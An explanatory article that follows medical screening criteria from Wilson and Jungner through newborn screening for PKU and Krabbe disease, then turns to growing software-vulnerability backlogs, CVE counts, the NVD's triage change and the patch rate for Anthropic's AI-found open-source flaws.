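Cancer screening trials can take twenty years to give a clear answer, and governments usually have to decide sooner. For more than half a century, most governments have started from the same checklist of criteria. Max Wilson, a medical officer at the British health ministry, and Gunnar Jungner, who ran the clinical chemistry department of a Swedish hospital, drew it up for the World Health Organization in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968). Laboratories were starting to automate blood tests, so testing whole populations looked easy. According to AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, a Canadian teaching text, the criteria were a response to the danger that screening could waste resources and do harm.

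### The ten criteria

| Subject | What should be true before screening starts |
|---|---|
| The disease | It is an important health problem. It has a recognisable latent or early stage. Doctors understand how it develops if nobody treats it. |
| The test | A suitable test exists. People find it acceptable. |
| The treatment | An accepted treatment exists. Doctors have agreed whom to treat as patients. |
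| The system | Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available. The cost is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole. Screening will continue over time. |

Wilson and Jungner thought that being able to treat the condition was perhaps the most important of their ten criteria. Someone who asks for a Huntington's test has a reason for wanting the answer, but a screening programme approaches people who feel well and have not asked to be tested. Its organisers therefore need to be confident that a positive result will help. This makes the rule stricter than the value-of-information formula, which also counts decisions about work, money or children. The treatment also has to work better before symptoms than after them, because otherwise screening adds only lead time, meaning that people learn of the disease sooner but fare no better.

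Doctors most need to agree in advance whom to treat when the test result is a number on a scale. Blood pressure and blood sugar rise gradually, with no natural line between healthy and ill people. If doctors have not agreed on a cutoff before screening starts, each has to choose one with a worried patient in the room, and many will lean towards treatment. Prostate screening spread without an agreed cutoff, years before most doctors were willing to monitor low-risk cancers.

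Wilson and Jungner set no thresholds for their criteria, such as how effective a treatment must be, and did not say whether a programme that fails one criterion can make up for it on the others. Two committees can therefore apply the list to the same evidence and disagree.

In 2008 Anne Andermann and colleagues reviewed the criteria that others had proposed since 1968 and published a second list. Andermann's slides describe the new themes as non-paternalism, evidence-based decisions and results-based management. Under the new list, organisers should define the programme's aims and target population at the start, plan how they will evaluate it, and let people make an informed choice about taking part. The list also explicitly requires that the overall benefits outweigh the harms.

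In 2018, Dobrow and colleagues used a systematic review and a structured vote of experts to reduce 367 published screening principles to 12. *Evaluating the Integration of Genomics into Cancer Screening Programmes* identifies eight that overlap with the 1968 list and four that are new. Three of the new ones are about running the programme: its ethics and acceptability, its benefits and harms, and its quality. *Evolving Principles for Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma Screening Programs* describes the same shift in focus, from the disease and the test towards coordination, data and oversight.

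The emphasis on informed choice complicates the treatment rule, because it is harder to explain why adults who may decide for themselves should not choose a test for an untreatable disease. This reasoning does not extend easily to newborns, who cannot choose, and most disputes about the treatment rule have been about them.

### Phenylketonuria

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. About one in 10,000 to 15,000 US babies has it. Affected babies seem healthy at birth, but phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the brain. Without treatment, most become severely intellectually disabled.

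The treatment for phenylketonuria (PKU) came before the screening test. In 1953 Horst Bickel and colleagues in Birmingham, England, reported giving a two-year-old girl with PKU a diet very low in phenylalanine. She improved, but quickly got worse when they put phenylalanine back into her food without telling her mother. In the early 1960s Robert Guthrie, a microbiologist in Buffalo, New York, developed a cheap test that needed only a few drops of blood dried on filter paper. Massachusetts made testing compulsory in 1963, and most other states soon followed.

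PKU meets the criteria well. The damage is severe, doctors have weeks to prevent it, and children who start the diet in that time usually have intelligence in the normal range. The diet is strict and unpleasant but rarely dangerous if doctors monitor it.

The early programmes were still weak on one criterion, agreement on whom to treat. Some babies have a mildly raised phenylalanine level that does no harm, and at first doctors could not always tell them from babies with PKU. Some healthy children therefore went on the diet, which could harm them if it was too strict, because everyone needs a little phenylalanine to grow. Doctors worked out safe limits over the following years. They could learn this way because a mistaken diet was easy to stop.

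### Krabbe disease in New York

Krabbe disease is also inherited and damages the brain, but its treatment is far more dangerous. People with the disease have too little of an enzyme that maintains myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. In the most severe form, babies become stiff and irritable by six months, and most die by age two. Other forms begin later in childhood or in adulthood. Doctors can give a baby blood-forming stem cells from a donor, which supply the missing enzyme, but they must first destroy the baby's own bone marrow with chemotherapy.

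In 2005 Escolar and colleagues reported on 25 babies who had this transplant. The 11 treated as newborns, before they had symptoms, developed better myelin and gained skills over a median of three years, although their movement and speech were delayed. The others, treated after symptoms began, improved very little. Parents campaigned for screening, and the New York legislature required it from August 2006, as *Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics* recounts.

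The state did not start carelessly. Specialists agreed on a referral system and a points score to decide which babies needed a transplant. An abnormal brain scan, for instance, counted for two points, and a baby with four or more became a candidate. Nobody had tested the score on real cases, because there were hardly any to test it on. The laboratory first measured the enzyme in each baby's blood spot and then sequenced the gene if the level was very low. These are the results for the first eight years:

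| Stage | Infants |
|---|---|
| Screened | 1,968,568 |
| Very low enzyme level, gene sequenced | 620 |
| Screened positive and referred to a specialist | 348 |
| Completed further tests | 346 |
| No risk or low risk | 295 |
| Moderate risk, no symptoms | 37 |
| High risk, no symptoms | 9 |
| Early infantile Krabbe disease | 5 |

Only 5 of 346 positive results were in babies with the disease the programme was looking for, a positive predictive value of 1.4%. The figure for New York's test for another inherited disorder, which affects how the body uses fat, was 58.7%. The mix of cases also differed from what experts had expected. At the published rate of 1 in 100,000, with 90% of patients having an infantile form, the state should have found about 18 babies with that form. It found five, along with 46 children who might fall ill years later or never.

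Four of the five babies had transplants, at 24 to 41 days old. Two died of complications before they were three months old. The other two were alive at five and eight, but neither could walk unaided, and the younger could not sit or hold up her head when doctors assessed her at three. The fifth child's parents declined the transplant after long counselling, and he died at about 18 months. Since most untreated babies die by two, the programme probably gave two children extra years of life with severe disabilities and shortened two others' lives by a year or more. *Newborn Screening for Lysosomal Disease* calls the results "discouraging reading", though with so few patients, chance could easily have made the outcomes somewhat better or worse.

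Two more babies scored enough points for a transplant, and their parents refused. Within weeks, new scans showed that the babies' myelin was developing, and doctors withdrew the recommendation. Both children were well at their last examinations, at 13 and 26 months. Transplants would have exposed them to a serious risk of death for no benefit. If the children had come through well, doctors might have counted the transplants as successes.

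The 46 children at moderate or high risk had no treatment to start and no reliable forecast. The protocol called for regular neurological examinations and, in the high-risk group, a spinal tap, a brain scan and nerve tests every four months in the first year. Most high-risk families did not complete the schedule.

### A better test for Krabbe disease

Much of New York's difficulty came from the test. In 2015 a laboratory began offering a test for psychosine, the toxic substance that builds up in people with Krabbe disease. In *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, Matern, Basheeruddin and colleagues (2024) asked state programmes what would have happened if they had reported only babies with both low enzyme activity and raised psychosine. With a cut-off of 10 nanomoles per litre, the seven states that replied would have caught every infantile case with no false positives, but would have missed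 babies whose disease began after infancy. A cut-off of 2 would have caught the late infantile cases too, with a few false positives.

Results from Illinois provide a rough check. The state's report, also titled *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, lists 494,147 samples, 288 positive results and eight diagnoses, a positive predictive value of 2.8%. If the state had required raised psychosine for a positive result, it would have had 20 positives, 40% of them true.

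Transplant results also looked better. In the seven states, ten of the eleven babies who had transplants were alive, including two with the late infantile form. That count must leave out at least some of New York's first eight years, because two of the four babies given transplants there in that period had died. The researchers include people who run state programmes and a transplant specialist. Survival is also a limited measure for a disease that leaves survivors disabled. *Pediatrician involvement in communicating positive newborn screening results for Krabbe disease* (2026) describes transplants as slowing the disease without curing it, since damage to the nerves outside the brain continues.

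A federal advisory committee keeps a national list of recommended newborn tests. It declined to add Krabbe disease in 2009 because the definition of the disease, the testing method and the benefit of transplants were all unclear. It declined again in February 2023, on a tied vote, citing false positives and a lack of data on treatment before symptoms. Supporters then proposed screening for the infantile form alone, reporting only babies with psychosine of at least 10 units. In 2024 the committee accepted the infantile form, a much narrower condition than the one New York had been testing for, and the health secretary added it to the list.

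### The case for screening without a cure

In 2006 two senior US health officials, Duane Alexander and Peter van Dyck, called for dropping the rule that newborns should be screened only for treatable conditions. The President's Council on Bioethics disagreed two years later and defended the 1968 criteria.

Parents of a child with a rare disease often spend years going from doctor to doctor before they get a diagnosis, and screening would spare them that search. It would also inform their decisions about having more children. If both parents carry a faulty copy of the Krabbe gene, each of their children has a one in four chance of the disease, and the parents may conceive again before an affected child falls ill. Screening would also help researchers, because without it only families with an affected older child would know to volunteer a baby for a prevention trial.

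Many affected families find these arguments convincing. In *Family Attitudes regarding Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, 165 of 170 respondents wanted every US state to screen. But the respondents came from patient registries, and 138 of them had a relative who was diagnosed only after symptoms appeared. None of those 138 had experienced a false alarm, and families like the 295 whose babies turned out to be at little or no risk would not appear in a patient registry.

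From 1990 to 2011, Wales offered parents a newborn test for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that progressively destroys boys' muscles and had no effective treatment at the time. The programme tested about 340,000 boys and found 56 with the disease. Researchers who followed the families reported great distress at first but no lasting damage to the bond between mother and baby, and many parents valued having time to plan. The parents had agreed to the test, and boys with a confirmed result were certain to become ill, so the Welsh experience does little to resolve concerns about uncertain results.

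That worry is about families like those of New York's 46 children, where a parent may watch for symptoms for decades in a child who may never have any. In *What New Parents Should Know About Newborn Screening* (2026), Drummond interviews a geneticist in Virginia who says that only 10 to 20% of the abnormal results his department follows up end in a diagnosis. Most of the false alarms last days or weeks, and it is reasonable to accept them in order to catch PKU. They are harder to justify if the children who do have the condition gain nothing from being found.

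Doctors and parents may also find it hard to do nothing. A result meant to inform a family can lead to a dangerous treatment with unproven benefit, as it nearly did for the two babies with improving scans.

Finally, testing a baby for a disease of adulthood takes away the choice of whether to know, which Huntington's clinics reserve for adults. A child whose record already shows a high risk of adult-onset Krabbe disease cannot later decide not to know. This objection does not apply to a disease that starts in infancy, because the child will never be able to make that choice. Parents could get much of the benefit for family planning by consenting to have their own genes tested before pregnancy.

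### Genome sequencing and the rule of actionability

Sequencing covers every gene in one test, so adding a disease to the search costs almost nothing. The criteria about the test and its cost therefore no longer keep the list short. The main limit is now the treatment criterion, called actionability. A finding is actionable if some available step improves the outcome.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) applied the rule in 2013 to secondary findings, meaning results unrelated to the reason for the test. A laboratory that sequences a patient's DNA to explain a heart defect can also see whether she carries a gene for hereditary breast cancer. ACMG named 56 genes that laboratories should always check and report. Nearly all were linked to a high risk of cancer or heart disease that doctors could reduce through surveillance, drugs or surgery. The list left out the Huntington's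 gene. By 2025 it had 84 genes.

At first ACMG wanted laboratories to report these findings whatever the patient's age and without asking whether the patient wanted them. Critics objected that this overrode the right not to know, and in 2014 ACMG said patients could opt out. The dispute also exposed an ambiguity in the rule, because whether a finding is actionable depends on whose outcome improves. A breast cancer gene is not actionable for a five-year-old girl, who would have no extra checks until adulthood, but it may be for her mother, who might carry the same gene without knowing it.

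The decision also depends on how well the risk is known. ClinGen, a US research consortium, scores each gene and condition from 0 to 3 on four measures: the severity of the harm, its likelihood, the effectiveness of the intervention, and the intervention's burden and risk to the patient. Likelihood is often the least certain, because most estimates come from families in which many people fell ill. Someone with the same variant but no such family history may face a much lower risk. For that reason, ACMG has said that its list is not meant for screening the general population.

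England is testing a version of the idea on newborns. The Generation Study, run by the government-owned company Genomics England with the NHS, aims to sequence 100,000 babies whose parents agree and to look for more than 200 conditions. A condition qualifies if:

- strong evidence shows that the gene variant causes it, and the laboratory can detect the variant reliably;
- a high proportion of people with the variant would have serious symptoms;
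- treatment before symptoms, or very early, leads to substantially better outcomes than treatment afterwards;
- every family can get the treatment.

These rules are more exact than the 1968 list. They exclude Huntington's disease and other adult-onset conditions, and they turn "accepted treatment" into a comparison between early and late treatment. The study plans to ask the children for their own consent when they reach 16.

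The second rule is the hardest to apply, as the Krabbe gene illustrates. Matern and colleagues counted more than 1,200 recorded variants of the gene, and researchers know the significance of fewer than 30%. Sequencing alone would have left New York with much the same list of babies with uncertain results, and a chemical test was needed to sort them. The British government nevertheless said in 2025, while the study was still recruiting, that it wanted every newborn in England to have the option of sequencing within ten years.

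Some parents want results that doctors may not be able to act on. In the GUARDIAN study in New York City, researchers offered parents sequencing of their newborns for 156 treatable conditions and let them add 99 disorders of development and seizures for which doctors can often do little. About 90% of participating parents added the second group. Those parents had already agreed to sequencing, so the figure probably overstates demand among parents in general.

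### The US newborn panel

More than 98% of the 3.6 million babies born in the US each year receive newborn screening, according to The Nation's Health. Each state decides what to test for, but most follow the national list, the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel. In 2001 the government contracted the American College of Medical Genetics (ACMG) to draft the first version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Heritable Disorders in Newborns and Children (ACHDNC)* (2025). The advisory committee was established in 2003.

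The Department of Health and Human Services abolished that committee on 3 April 2025, weeks before it was due to discuss Duchenne muscular dystrophy and metachromatic leukodystrophy (MLD), a brain disease similar to Krabbe. A spokesperson attributed the decision to an order to shrink the federal government, according to MS NOW's *Kennedy axes HHS committee advising states on genetic screening for newborns*.

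The department added MLD and Duchenne in December 2025, after public comment and evidence reports but without a committee vote. The case for MLD is strong. In the data behind the US approval of its gene therapy, all the children with the most severe form who were treated before symptoms appeared were alive at six, compared with 58% of untreated children. Duchenne fits the treatment criterion less well. Its first gene therapy was licensed only for children aged four and over, and the main trial did not show a significant benefit on its main measure, so a newborn diagnosis mostly gives parents time to prepare.

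By March 2026 the panel had 40 core conditions and 26 secondary ones, according to the Surge to Save Newborns Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that wants $173 million in federal money to help states catch up. The group says it can take ten years or more for all 50 states to adopt a new test.

In August 2026 HRSA set up a replacement for the committee. *HHS moves to standardize newborn health screenings* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the Association of Public Health Laboratories will receive $700,000 to run a workgroup of state officials, families, clinicians and researchers. The workgroup will meet in public at least three times a year and consider genomic sequencing as well as single conditions. HRSA will still commission independent evidence reviews, and the health secretary will still make the final decision. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD, 2026) welcomed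 the workgroup as a continuation of the committee's work on the panel. ACMG had meanwhile started its own volunteer group, the Newborn Screening Collaborative, which reviews conditions and advises states but has no official role in the federal panel.

### What the criteria have prevented

No law obliges a government to follow Wilson and Jungner, and their influence depends on whether someone checks the evidence before screening starts. *Association between use of systematic reviews and national policy recommendations* (2018) compared 276 recommendations on newborn screening from 14 countries. Only 60 drew on a systematic review, which uses a stated method to search for all the relevant studies. Of those, 38% favoured screening, compared with 63% of the rest. Committees may order full reviews mainly when the case for screening is doubtful, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is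 large enough to suggest that reviewing the evidence carefully makes committees more cautious.

The criteria have probably kept national screening lists shorter. England routinely tests newborns' blood for about ten conditions, far fewer than most US states, and no country screens babies for Huntington's disease. In the US, the federal committee's refusals to recommend Krabbe screening gave its supporters a reason to find a better test and a narrower target.

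Despite the refusal, 11 states were screening for Krabbe disease by early 2024 without a federal recommendation, most under pressure from families. The criteria also did not prevent Japan from screening babies nationwide for neuroblastoma before doctors knew how often the tumours disappear on their own. They had little effect on tests that clinics sell directly to patients, such as thyroid scans in South Korea.

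Programmes are also slow to narrow once they have started. Nine of the 11 states were measuring psychosine by 2024, but only Georgia and Kentucky used it to decide whether a baby's result was positive. Matern and colleagues found that outside contracts and the cost of changing computer systems kept the others from doing so. The main reason was fear of missing someone, even someone who would not fall ill until adulthood.

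## What happens when software flaws are found faster than they are fixed?

A newborn screening programme needs a laboratory, a budget and usually a committee's approval before it can test any babies. But anyone can download an open-source program and search it for flaws, even if nobody is ready to fix them. In 2026 far more people did this, many of them with AI models, and the number of published flaws more than doubled.

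### How scanners find flaws

The most common kind of scanner looks for published flaws. It lists the programs on a computer, reads their version numbers and compares them with a database of vulnerable versions. This takes little effort, but it cannot find new flaws. It can also report flaws that have already been fixed, because some suppliers of Linux systems repair an old version without adopting the new version number.

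A scanner can overlook a vulnerable program. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, released a patch for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax scanned its systems about a week later, but the scan missed a vulnerable copy. Attackers got in through it in May and took personal data on about 147 million people.

Static analysis searches code for new flaws without running it. A typical rule traces user input through the program and raises an alarm if that input reaches a database command unchecked. The tool can cover every line, but it often cannot detect when another part of the program makes the dangerous path impossible, so many alarms are false.

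Fuzzing runs a program on millions of damaged or random inputs and saves any that make it crash. Developers can then repeat the crash with the same input, which confirms that the bug is real. Fuzzing misses flaws that cause no crash, such as a forgotten password check, and flaws in code that the inputs never reach.

AI models can look for flaws that take some understanding of the code's purpose to recognise. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a scanner that follows data from file to file instead of matching known patterns, and then drafts a patch. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), AI tools can do several things for curl that older analysers could not. They can point out code that does not do what its comment describes, breaks the rules of a network protocol or misuses another library, and they can check versions of curl for machines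 that the project does not have.

Stenberg's team had fuzzed and analysed curl for years before using AI tools. Three of these tools still led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He has not seen an AI tool find a new kind of flaw, only many more of the familiar kinds.

### From a finding to an installed patch

Someone first has to reproduce a new flaw by making the program misbehave as predicted. They then report it privately to the maintainer, who works out the cause, changes the code and checks that nothing else breaks. The project releases a new version, which every user has to install. Equifax failed at this last step, leaving a patch uninstalled that had been available for two months.

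Installing a patch is harder when one program contains another. In December 2021 developers learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to record their activity. Google engineers counted more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on a vulnerable version. In over 80% of them, Log4j was inside another component, so the maintainers often had to wait for someone else to update first.

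### Why a backlog grows

Suppose that a project receives 50 confirmed flaws a week and has enough people to fix 40. Ten more stay open every week:

open flaws after n weeks = n × (50 − 40)

If the team works through them in order, a new report waits as long as it takes to clear the ones ahead of it:

| Time passed | Open flaws | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 130 | About 3 weeks |
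| 1 year | 520 | 13 weeks |
| 2 years | 1,040 | 26 weeks |
| 4 years | 2,080 | 1 year |

If a team finds 50 flaws a week and fixes 40, its queue grows by 10 a week. The queue has no upper limit if the team doesn't fix flaws faster as it lengthens. A better scanner that found 100 flaws a week would make the queue grow by 60 a week, six times as fast. With the original scanner, hiring enough people to fix 50 a week would stop the growth but would not shorten the queue. If the team hired them after a year, a new report would still wait more than ten weeks.

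A backlog of flaws can level off if people fix more when more are open. In 2019 Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which studied the scan records of several hundred companies, reported that a typical company, whatever its size, closed about one in ten of its open flaws each month. These companies were mostly installing other people's patches. At that rate, a company that gains 1,000 flaws a month would see its backlog level off at 10,000, where it closes as many as it gains. If new flaws doubled to 2,000 a month, the backlog would level off at 20,000, but only if staff could close 2,000 a month. If they could not, the backlog would grow without limit, as in the first example.

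### How many flaws people publish

Companies, open-source projects and other authorised organisations publish known flaws as numbered CVE records (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) give these totals:

| Year | CVE records published |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 28,300 |
| 2024 | 39,700 |
| 2025 | 47,800 |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,900 |

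October 2026 had about 17,000 CVEs, four times as many as October 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Other trackers give slightly different totals. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 100,222 on 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

In June 2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVEs, or publicly catalogued software flaws (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The actual total passed that forecast in September.

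Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic itself with only 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

The number of CVE records can rise without software getting worse. The Linux project began issuing its own records in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of ordinary bug fixes. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) traces almost all of the unexpected rise in the first four months of 2026 to two organisations that published far more than before. The count also omits some flaws, because large cloud companies often repair AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, according to Google researchers cited in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many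 flaws exist, but a better guide to how many notices security teams have to handle.

### The US database that stopped analysing every flaw

A CVE record may contain little more than the fact that a flaw exists. For years NIST, the US standards agency, analysed every record and added a severity score and a list of affected products to its National Vulnerability Database. Scanners that match version numbers rely on such lists.

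NIST's backlog grew much like the one in the invented example. According to avleonov's *On November 13, NIST NVD finally admitted the obvious*, NIST received 1,136 new records in one week of November 2024 and analysed 510, with 19,860 already waiting. That week, the backlog grew by 626. To clear it within a year while keeping up with new records, the staff would have had to analyse about 1,500 a week, three times as many as they did.

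NIST (2026) reports that it analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerability records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fewer than the number of new records that year. On 15 April 2026 the agency stopped trying to analyse every record and began giving priority to those that meet certain criteria, such as flaws in critical software. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the publisher has supplied one. NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and invites users to request an analysis by email. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said NIST computer scientist Harold Booth, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

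NIST also moved older unanalysed records into a category called "Not Scheduled". *nvd gives up* (Jericho, 2026) compares NIST's public dashboard on two consecutive days. The number of records awaiting analysis fell from 32,495 to 3,255, and the number in the category that became "Not Scheduled" rose by almost exactly the same amount. NIST had announced the move, but someone who looked only at the first number could think the agency had caught up.

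Poleg (2026) calculates in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* that NIST was scoring about an eighth of new records by mid-2026, down from over 90% in early 2024. Most records still have a score from the organisation that published them. The main losses are a second opinion and a consistent product list. Companies that relied on NIST for either now have to get it elsewhere or do without.

### Time to patch and time to attack

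A backlog matters most if attackers exploit a flaw before users install the patch. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Part of this drop may reflect the surge in new flaws, which gives attackers more recent ones to choose from.

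Some attacks come much sooner. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a device that controls supermarket refrigeration, and recorded the first attempt to use one of them an hour and forty minutes after they appeared in the US database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so its owners can only take it off the internet or replace it.

Companies are generally slower than this. At the 2019 rate of one in ten a month, half of any batch of flaws would still be open after six months. Companies move faster on flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that the median repair took 32 days for such flaws in firewalls and other devices that connect a company to the internet, though companies fully repaired only about 54% of them during the year.

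The two sets of times are not directly comparable, because the 80 days cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck estimates that they use about 1.4%, while Google's researchers, who count differently, estimate 0.23%. A company that fixes a tenth of its flaws each month may be fairly safe if that tenth includes the ones attackers will use.

### Anthropic's open-source findings

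In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing and used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its public dashboard covers the open-source work. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the May figures, which are compared here with the latest ones from Anthropic:

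| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

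Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported findings by May and 12% by November. Between those months, the models added about 91 candidates a day, Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws in the 4,458 reports that have no known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more.

#### Why the stages do not form a funnel

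Nobody has checked most of the candidates, so dividing 629 by 37,966 does not show that fewer than 2% of the findings were worth fixing. The outside firms did not review nearly two thirds of the reports, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after review. Some of the others duplicate bugs that maintainers already knew about, and Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many of the rest.

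The later rows are not strict subsets of one another either. A patch counts even if the maintainer never replied to the report. Anthropic also counts 733 advisory numbers issued for its findings. That is more than the number of patches, because one finding can have two advisory numbers and can receive them before its patch is ready. Only some of those advisories are public so far.

Totals can even fall when duplicates are found. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number reported, were lower in November than in October because the company had found that many reports described the same bug as another of its findings. The November total is therefore more accurate, and some maintainers must have spent time reading about the same bug twice.

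Findings can also go out of date before they are reported. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

#### Why so few patches?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself. Anthropic's reports were also adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers.

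The first reason had weakened by November, when all 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch. The true proportion still unfixed is lower, because some reports were duplicates or false positives and nobody knows how many silent patches Anthropic missed. But maintainers must also have patched flaws from some of the newer reports, which would leave more of the May reports open.

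The figures fit the third reason better. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, although maintainers may not have replied to the most recent ones yet. Anthropic still describes checking by outside firms as the slowest step. Slow checking explains why so few candidates become reports, but not why eight reports go out for every known patch. Faster checking would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue.

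Anthropic also said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only bugs already patched, which were then 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported at that severity. It left out the bugs that take longer to patch, so two weeks is too optimistic as a forecast for a new report.

### What the critics doubt

Some security experts, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, questioned whether the numbers meant what Anthropic implied. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust results it would not publish.

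Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of flaws that attackers could still use. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full text. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the finding since publishing the hash. The hashes do not help outsiders judge whether the thousands of unpublished findings are real or serious, which was Schneier's complaint.

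Garrity found that the published numbers were inconsistent. In late summer the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones, which made him question the claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. The gap between 421 and 202 is harder to explain than the withdrawals. Anthropic also withdraws findings that duplicate a known bug or get a new hash after an edit, so the withdrawals are weak evidence for his doubt.

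#### Severity ratings

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic had published a similar gap in May. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, agreed with the model's rating for 62.4% of 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical.

Selection accounts for part of the difference. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so findings that Claude overrated are more likely to reach a maintainer than those it underrated. A second opinion on these findings will be lower on average, even if Claude overrates findings as often as it underrates them. Maintainers may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own code. Whatever the cause, if nine findings in ten are rated high or critical, the ratings give maintainers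 little help in choosing which to fix first.

#### What curl's developers found

In May an outside tester ran Mythos Preview on curl and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all were genuine.

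In November curl joined another Anthropic service, which scans important open-source projects for free. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an email that arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but they mainly decide whether a bug is real. A similar share of curl's batch, 41 of 45 reports (91%), identified a real problem. The developers considered only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities.

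Curl may also be an unusually hard case. Experts have searched its code for years, so few serious flaws remain, and the team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. A project that nobody had examined before would probably get more useful results. But the same team also handled reports from other sources in 2026, and only about 43% of those were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this batch.

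### When the finder can also fix the flaw

Repairs go much faster when the people who find the flaws also control the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's staff could judge the findings, write the patches and release them. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users had little to do.

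In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, which companies use to scan their own software, business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of in November. Anthropic's explanation is that companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination. The count comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and doesn't measure how serious the flaws were. Customers may also have fixed the easiest flaws first.

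Even so, the same kind of model led to very different numbers of repairs depending on who received its findings. An employee who finds a flaw in company code can ask the colleague who wrote the code, and does not have to persuade a stranger that the flaw matters. Because the company pays its employees, it can also assign more of them to repairs when the queue grows.

When large suppliers fix flaws faster, their customers have more work to do. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 622 flaws in July, a record at the time. The November update fixed more than a thousand, and October's fixed even more. Companies that use Microsoft's products have to test and install these patches, so part of the backlog has moved from Microsoft to its customers.

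### The load on volunteer maintainers

Most open-source maintainers cannot assign more staff. Some asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. In January, Curl, which has far more support than most projects, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming its team.

Those earlier reports were often worthless, and closing the programme removed a reason to send them. The later ones are mostly accurate, so they are harder to dismiss. Up to May 2026, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. When the 45 reports arrived, Stenberg entered them into the project's tracker over several days to spare his colleagues. The team reached a first verdict on all of them, but 11 bugs were still open when he wrote about it.

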